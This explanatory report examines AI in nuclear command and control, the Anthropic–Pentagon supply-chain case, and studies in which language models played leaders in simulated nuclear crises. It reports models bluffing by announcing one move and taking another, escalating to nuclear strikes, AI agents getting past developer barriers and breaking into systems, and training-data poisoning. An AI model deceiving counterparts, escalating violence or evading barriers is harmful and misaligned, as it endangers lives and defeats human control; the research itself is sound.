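Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the government had misused the first law and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

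On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, upholding the label under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might interfere with a system. The majority also found that the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

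Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. But human soldiers' ability to refuse orders helps protect against a coup. An army that bought only models that never refuse would lose that protection in exchange for reliability in battle.

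Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials have also asked the court to reconsider, arguing in a filing that developers will avoid building in safeguards if they can be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

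## How could an AI come to influence or start a nuclear launch?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and radio links bring him warnings and carry his orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that this network includes 250 separate systems.

These systems, and the people who run them, must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the "always/never rule". An AI that relayed orders faster would help ensure that the weapons work when ordered, but every machine that can act without a person makes it harder to guarantee that they never work without such an order.

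### How does an American launch work?

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of the rockets, and ground radars would pick up the missiles later in flight. The two sensor types work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to fool both. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that rule-based programs already identify a launch, calculate the missile's path and pass the result to people to check. Newer software would learn from examples instead. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Such a program might misjudge a missile unlike any it had learned from, and nobody has data from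 a real nuclear attack to train it on.

Officers then judge whether an attack is under way. At the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD), a program called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would add other intelligence and look for connections that analysts miss. Agahi warns that an AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. If a single program processes both satellite and radar signals, one error in it can also make them seem to agree, so that one kind of sensor is no longer an independent check on the other.

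If the warning looks serious, the president joins a conference call with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the main commanders. Hays describes a series of such calls, held in turn to assess the warning, coordinate a response and oversee the sending of orders. When a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning of a Soviet attack in 1979, officials held a call to assess the threat but went no further. AI has no publicly known part in these calls. US Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays suggests tools that simulate how an enemy might react to each American move. Faster analysis would give leaders more time to think, unless they acted sooner instead.

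The president can choose a plan that officers prepared in advance, have them adapt one to the crisis, or wait. AI could help draw up the options, which would give it influence over the decision without any authority, because a president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option that wasn't presented.

To order a launch, the president proves who he is with codes from a card he keeps near him. The codes would stop an impostor, even an AI with a perfect copy of his voice, but they offer no protection if the real president believes a false warning.

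The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several separate routes. If an enemy jammed one route, AI could quickly find another. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could also accidentally cut important people out of the conversation.

Finally, the crews check that the message is genuine. At least two people have to act together, and nobody knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most American warheads also have electronic locks, so nobody can arm them without the right code. Hays thinks AI could help to spot irregularities at this stage, but notes that the locks are meant to slow people down. A crew can't call back a missile after launch, but a bomber can still turn round.

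### How much time is there?

Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some others, such as one from a submarine. The president gets only part of that time. In a made-up example, the sensors need two minutes, the officers three, the conference call three, and the order and launch five. Those 13 minutes would leave the president 17 minutes of a 30-minute warning, or 2 minutes of a 15-minute one.

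The president faces this deadline only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. He could also wait until the first warheads explode or until the whole attack is over, because submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate. The United States deliberately doesn't say which it would do. If the president trusts the submarines to survive, waiting gives him much more time to decide than any software could save.

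Other nuclear states have different arrangements, and most publish less about them. The British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines have similar orders. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly each have a briefcase for sending nuclear orders. China and India have traditionally stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles, which made a quick launch on a false alarm less likely, but both have been moving towards higher readiness.

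### How much AI is already involved?

Experts disagree about AI's role in nuclear operations, partly because they define AI differently. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as AI, and conclude that it has been part of nuclear operations for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he seems to mean newer kinds of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, however, lists some parts of command and control among the places where AI is now in use.

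Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write about military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that putting AI into nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though some nuclear projects continue, for instance in cybersecurity.

An AI could still contribute to a nuclear launch in four ways:

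- It could mislead the people who decide.
- It could break into the system or forge information, either on its own or for a human attacker.
- It could provoke a crisis between nuclear states without touching their weapons.
- A government could give it the authority to launch.

### How could a false warning cause a launch?

Computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack long before modern AI. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising Moon. Its designers hadn't allowed for echoes from so far away, which take about two and a half seconds to return. Officers had good reason to doubt the warning, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

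On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that Soviet leaders might have retaliated immediately if he had reported an attack. Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

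In both cases people knew something that the sensors couldn't detect. The alarms were also more likely to be false than real, because when attacks are very rare, even very good sensors produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. (All these figures are illustrative.) Over 10 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the alarms would be:

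real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

chance that an alarm is real: 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

This is an example of Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining new evidence with how likely something was beforehand. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1% |
| Better software cuts false alarms to 0.01% of days | 9% |
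| Two fully independent systems both raise the alarm | 91% |
| Two systems both raise the alarm, but the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| One system raises the alarm in a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 | 91% |

A second independent system helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first, but most of the benefit disappears if the two share even a small part of their errors. Using a single AI to interpret both satellite and radar data is dangerous because it could introduce such shared errors. The last row shows how much the political situation matters, since the same signal is almost certainly false in a quiet week but probably real in a severe crisis.

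### Would people question the computer?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and stop checking its conclusions. It is easy to fall into because a good warning system is right almost every day. In the example, a false alarm occurs about once every three years. If officers recognise 99 of every 100 false alarms, they believe one about every 270 years. If they trust the computer more and recognise only 90, they believe one about every 27 years.

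Better software could make this worse. If false alarms fell to 0.01 per cent of days, the system would produce one about every 27 years, so an officer might serve a whole career without seeing one. If one did occur, the officer would find it very convincing.

Hays argues that human oversight often fails under time pressure, even when a person must formally approve the decision. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The case is better evidence of the danger of haste than of automation bias, because the ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

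AI could also prevent false alarms. Agahi suggests that it could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings, and Hays thinks clearer warnings could leave time for longer discussions among more people. Both benefits hold if the new software replaces guesswork and leaves the separate checks in place. Officers would also need regular practice with convincing simulated false alarms, because real false alarms would become too rare to learn from.

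Misleading information could come from intelligence analysis as well as from warning systems. Shanahan points out that analysts could use a language model to study a rival's intentions, and that their conclusions could reach the president without anyone mentioning the model. In 2025 he considered such models too unreliable and opaque for this work. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would be useful but hard to enforce, because an analyst may not know that a colleague used AI to write one paragraph of an earlier report.

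Agahi gives an example from conventional war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 that killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a result of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. But poor intelligence misled military planners long before AI, so the strike is a better argument for careful checking than against AI.

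### Could an AI break in or forge an order?

To launch a nuclear missile, an intruder would have to produce a valid order, send it through military channels and get at least two people to act on it, or else bypass both the people and the locks. Guessing the codes, as the computer in *WarGames* tries to do, would not be enough. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face gained control of servers, which would not by itself get two officers in a missile silo to turn their keys.

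This protection could weaken. Much of American nuclear command and control still uses old analogue equipment, which the military is replacing with digital systems. Hays expects these to be faster and more resilient, but also to give attackers new ways in, including through the companies that supply the parts. An AI inside the system would be another target. For example, attackers could tamper with its training data so that it later mistakes one kind of object for another.

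Shanahan also worries about AI agents working for the military itself. He argues that it is much harder to enforce limits on what an agent does than to direct it towards a task. The incidents of 2026 support his argument, since agents with ordinary tasks got around barriers set by their developers or a website's owners.

Forging a warning would be easier than forging an order, because a warning needs no codes and works if people believe it. Shanahan suggests that an enemy could fake a recording of a political or military leader, or use language models to write false messages for particular officials. Independent sensors are a strong defence against this, because a fake video of a Russian general announcing an attack doesn't produce the heat that satellites detect when missiles are launched.

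A forgery could still make a false alarm more convincing. If the fake video appeared an hour before a sensor failed, officers might think the two confirmed each other. A direct line to the other government would let leaders ask about the video, though they would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

### How could AI provoke a nuclear crisis?

An AI might also give leaders real reasons to fear an attack. If the president then ordered a launch, codes, locks and loyal crews would not stop it, because the order would be genuine.

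Shanahan is especially concerned about AI that can find submarines and mobile missile launchers. These weapons discourage an attack because an enemy can't be sure of destroying them all. If a country believed that its rival could track all its submarines, it might fear losing them in a surprise attack and feel pressure to fire first. The rival could expect this and consider striking even earlier. This could happen even if both countries' AI systems worked perfectly and controlled no weapons.

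The tracking would have to be extremely good to make an attack safe. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But frightened leaders might not wait for tracking that good. As Shanahan notes, the mere belief that a rival is giving AI a larger role in nuclear decisions could be destabilising.

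Computer attacks could also start a crisis. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for more than a month, but Australia is an American ally and the files had no military importance. If a similar agent had entered a rival's missile-warning network during a confrontation, the rival could reasonably have thought the United States was preparing to attack, and the American government might not have known enough to explain the intrusion.

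A conventional war could also spread to nuclear systems by mistake. Hays explains that one group of American satellites carries nuclear orders but mostly handles ordinary military messages. An enemy that attacked the satellites to disrupt ordinary operations might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. An AI used to choose targets in such a war could recommend the satellites for good tactical reasons without accounting for how Washington would interpret the attack.

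Automated systems on opposing sides might also react to each other faster than people could follow. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered because prices can rise again. In a military crisis, the main protection is to require the machines to stop at a set point and wait for people, and a government may be reluctant to do this if it thinks its rival won't.

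### Why would a state let a machine decide?

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system during the Cold War, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it worked in stages after someone had activated it:

1. Sensors looked for radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
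3. If it couldn't, it assumed that the leaders were dead and transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter could therefore decide who had authority to launch, but a person still had to use that authority. It also needed stronger evidence than an early-warning satellite provides. The reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm would not have been enough, because it produced no explosion and didn't cut off communication with Moscow. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system may still be active in some form.

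The Soviet Union built Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. The system might also have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knows his country will retaliate after his death has less reason to launch before he is sure an attack is real. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter Americans who didn't know about it.

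Two American nuclear strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argue that the United States needs a system of this kind. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe its purpose as deterring a nuclear attack on Washington. The argument is that newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, leave less time to respond, and an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought it could destroy the American leadership and its communications before anyone ordered retaliation. An automatic system would remove that temptation.

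The United States already relies on people to deal with this problem. Hays describes flying command posts from which a senior officer could direct nuclear operations if the centres on the ground stopped working. Britain relies on its letters and submarine captains. Supporters of automation would have to show that these arrangements are too weak to deter an attack and that using a machine would be safer than strengthening them.

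The daily attack risk of 1 in 100,000 in the Bayes example means one attack about every 274 years. An automatic system that deterred a tenth of those attacks would prevent one about every 2,740 years. Assuming that an accidental war would be as bad as a deterred one, the system would do more good than harm only if it started a war by mistake less often than that. Engineers couldn't test it for long enough, or under realistic enough conditions, to establish that it was this safe.

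### Would automated threats be more convincing?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten other countries. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Giving a computer control of the launch would have a similar effect, because it would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless somebody had programmed it to take them into account.

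Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would order the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

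The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In both, each person read only one version. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

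| | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | no clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

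In the first experiment, the automated threat made some people more cautious. Of those who read about it, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary threat. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported military action, depending on the version.

The results from the members of parliament are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. In theory, people back down because they find the automated threat more believable. The politicians didn't find it more believable, but they were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about their estimates, or thought that an automated system would give them a better excuse to back down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarises the automated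 threats as more credible and more effective, which makes the findings sound more consistent than they were.

The experiments also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting the other side to believe it. The text simply told participants that the system was switched on. A real government could announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it, and its opponents would suspect this. To convince them, it might have to show them how the system worked, which could help them defeat it. A leader might also refuse to give up control, since he couldn't stop the system if the other side didn't back down.

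Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation, and warn that such a system could malfunction or be hacked. They fear that a reckless government might accept these risks to gain an advantage in a crisis. The computer wouldn't need much intelligence to launch missiles, since a fixed rule connecting a radar signal to a launch order would be enough. If two rivals each adopted such a rule, a false alarm could cause one to launch its missiles, and the other would then respond to a real attack.

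## What do language models choose in simulated nuclear crises?

Unlike with a fixed launch rule, nobody can be sure in advance how a language model will respond to a description of a crisis. Researchers have therefore had models play leaders and advisers in invented crises. The results range from almost no nuclear strikes to a strike nearly every time, and one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, has produced both.

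In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of one language model in charge of eight invented countries. They ran the game separately with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On each of 14 simulated days, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 27, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

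All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against one another but rarely launched nuclear weapons. One of the five models was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training against harmful answers, so Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately.

### Payne's tournament

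In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One country had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a much larger army.

Each turn, both models went through three steps before either saw the other's move. A model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's honesty and its own judgement. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced a move, which Payne calls the signal, and chose the move it would actually make, which he calls the action.

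A model could bluff by signalling one action and taking another. Claude and GPT-5.2 acted roughly as they had announced in 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini in only half. Claude's actions mostly matched its signals while the stakes were low, but once it moved towards nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. If a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the game replaced the choice with one up to three steps more severe. The game told only the model whose choice it had replaced that the action was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

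One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, with a limit of 20 turns, shows how these rules worked together. GPT-5.2 was losing. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 Gemini predicted another conventional attack and dismissed the nuclear warnings as a bluff. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. An accident then turned them into an all-out attack on cities.

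### Did the models use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games?

Payne writes that "tactical nuclear use" occurred in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. He counts every game in which at least one side reached the option of a limited nuclear strike or anything above it. But two of the higher options are only threats. In one, a country aims at major cities and demands surrender, and in the other it prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. A game in which a model threatened cities and neither side fired would therefore count as nuclear use.

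The figures also include options that the models reached by accident, so the models fired nuclear weapons in at most 95 per cent of games. The paper gives a separate figure, also 95 per cent, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. These signals can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Share of the model's games in which it reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
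|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack | 0% | 7% (one game) | 14% (two games) |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents: it had chosen tactical strikes in one game and a last warning in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war. It did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the instructions, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation".

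Nuclear threats were almost universal and limited strikes were common, but a model deliberately chose an all-out attack only once in 21 games. This is only mildly reassuring, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The strikes and threats also rarely worked. Payne looked at 28 turns in which a model chose a limited strike or something more severe and the game continued, and the opponent backed down after four.

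### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when it had a deadline. Nine of the games could run for 40 turns, while the other 12 had limits of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its games. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and reached that level in every game. In one game it reasoned that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

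Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its restraint through training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. He thinks this training sets a high threshold for violence, but that enough pressure can overcome it. He can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish its training details.

The deadlines may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win an entire mineral deposit. In another, the enemy was about to overthrow the government, and the instructions included the advice that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these higher stakes as much as to the shortage of time. Payne didn't run the same story with and without a deadline, which would have separated the two effects.

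Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The models made about 650 choices and never picked a concession. Their most conciliatory choice, made 45 times, was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from training to escalate but not to give in, or may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

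The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lose their country its allies or encourage other rivals. The score did not count lives saved, so a model trying only to win had little reason to concede anything.

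But this doesn't explain all of the models' choices. A symbolic concession would have given up hardly any more territory than pulling back the troops, and GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint in the long games even though it was losing.

### A calmer result

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models single questions instead of running a game. The team works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and the wording to turn these into 9,514 questions, then put each question to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

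In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a country with nuclear weapons. It could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended one.

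The answers were not very stable. They were the same in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. But even a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five attempts only about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). More worryingly, on 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others.

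Changing the country's name also made a large difference. Across all the models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. The gap may reflect countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

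### Why do the two studies look so different?

Much of the difference arises because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues report shares of single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices, and one severe choice was enough for the game to count towards the 95 per cent.

As a rough estimate from Payne's figures, the models chose a limited strike or something more severe between 28 and 70 times out of about 650 choices, or 4 to 11 per cent of the time. The lower figure counts only the 28 turns that he examined, which leave out the last turn of each game. The upper figure includes those last turns, which could add at most 42 more choices.

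The calculation also works in the other direction. If a model chose a nuclear attack 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one in 31 choices would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

If it chose a nuclear threat or attack 8 per cent of the time, like the most restrained model in the benchmark, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.92³¹ ≈ 92%

Both calculations treat the choices as independent, but in a real game one side's threat often provokes the other. Even so, they show that rates as low as those in the benchmark could produce nuclear threats in almost every game. They don't fully explain how often Payne's models went beyond threats.

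The rest of the difference probably comes from the game, which gave Payne's models an opponent, a score and a chance to win, all absent from the benchmark. The wording of the instructions seems to matter less. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

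### Asking in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models an even stronger reason to launch. In the scenario, a country called Alpha has nuclear weapons, while its rival Beta has none and can't retaliate. After nine rounds of competition for an invented resource, the model advises Alpha in the tenth and last round, when a launch guarantees victory. The model's instructions stress that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and never mention civilians or ethics.

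Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 attempts for each combination of model, language and situation. In the first situation, Alpha was far behind and could win only by launching. In the second, the two countries were level. In the third, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching. The table shows how often four of the models launched, in English and then in Japanese.

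| Model | Alpha far behind | Level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Using Japanese instead of English made the Claude models and Gemini Pro more cautious, but only where they had already shown some caution in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most attempts regardless of language, even when Alpha was already winning.

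To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha far ahead and the question in English, Claude launched in 93 per cent of attempts when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With the question in Japanese, it launched in 80 per cent of attempts when it reasoned in English and 7 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question.

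Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons emphasizes victims more, and that models learn this emphasis in training. Claude did mention moral consequences and civilian deaths more often in Japanese. But French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was far ahead, so the memory of Hiroshima can't be the only explanation. French had the opposite effect on Gemini Pro, which launched every time.

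The experiment also showed that an instruction containing no information about the crisis can change a model's answer as much as translation can. In English, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of attempts when given no instruction about how to reason, and in 93 per cent when told to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway.

### What would carry over to a real crisis?

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

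| What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer single questions (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended a nuclear attack in under 2% of answers |
| Play a long game (Payne) | Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of games |
| Play a game with a deadline (Payne) | Reached that level in 100% of games |
| Advise on attacking a defenceless rival, in English (Touchent) | Launched in 100% of attempts |

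GPT-5.2's behaviour in a real crisis would depend on the instructions, the available options and the time limit, so no single number describes how willing it is to use nuclear weapons. Each of the studies simplified these conditions.

The stakes in these simulations were invented, so nobody would die if a model launched a nuclear weapon. Two of the studies scored players on territory or minerals. Human war games have the same weakness, but human players can imagine their own families under attack. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

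**The models had to choose from a list.** They couldn't ask for more information, consult an ally or wait for another satellite to confirm a warning. Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a small sample of questions, and the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached, so the list may not have distorted the results much.

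**Calling it a game avoided refusals.** Touchent reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the question was presented as a board game. The results therefore don't account for refusals, which might be a safeguard in practice. But models used by the military might not refuse, since the Pentagon has already objected to a supplier whose model declined to answer questions.

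A model may also behave more violently in a simulation because it thinks that nothing is real. But it could do the same in a real crisis that it mistakes for a game. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.7 twice treated a real company as part of the exercise.

Companies have since released newer models, which Payne warned might behave differently. There is little reason to assume that greater capability will make them more restrained. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models, describes a study by Xu and colleagues that ran 14,400 simulations with AI agents. According to the survey, the agents could take catastrophic actions and deceive without anyone directing them to, and stronger reasoning often increased the risk.

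Touchent's results show no simple relationship between a model's size and how often it launched. When Alpha was far ahead and the question was in English, Anthropic's small Haiku model launched in 7 per cent of attempts, the mid-sized Sonnet in 40 per cent and the large Opus in none.

None of the three 2026 studies included human players, so it is also unclear whether people would do better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Payne summarises the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but Touchent quotes a more cautious passage from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The simulation had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether a president would be more careful with nuclear weapons than a model.

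### What do the results mean for advisers and deciders?

Governments are much more likely to use a language model as an adviser than to let it order a launch. Rivera and colleagues consider advisory use safer because a person can reject the advice. But they warn that people could rely on the advice so heavily that the model would in practice be making the decisions.

An AI adviser can be dangerous without recommending an attack. The models in the benchmark almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they suggested nuclear threats fairly often. A leader who accepted such a suggestion could provoke the other side, and Payne's games contain many examples of one threat leading to another. Jensen and colleagues also worry that nuclear threats could come to seem normal if advisers readily propose them.

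Another problem is that a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers, and five officers each ask it once. The chance that at least one receives that recommendation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An officer who wanted to make a threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one, then show his superiors only that answer.

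Staff could reduce this risk by asking the same question many times, varying the wording, the language and the country's name, and reporting all the answers. They would have to do most of this before a crisis, because a president with ten minutes to decide can't wait for the tests. Consistent answers wouldn't be enough, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation questions, but it also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

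People would need much stronger evidence that a model was safe before giving it the authority to launch, because nobody would compare its answers before it acted. On about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation questions, it could choose a nuclear option in one run and not in another. Testers could also misjudge it badly. Someone who had watched only GPT-5.2's long games would have considered it almost too peaceful, but those games might not show how it would respond to a real missile warning, which comes with a deadline.

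## How much destruction could an AI with nuclear weapons cause?

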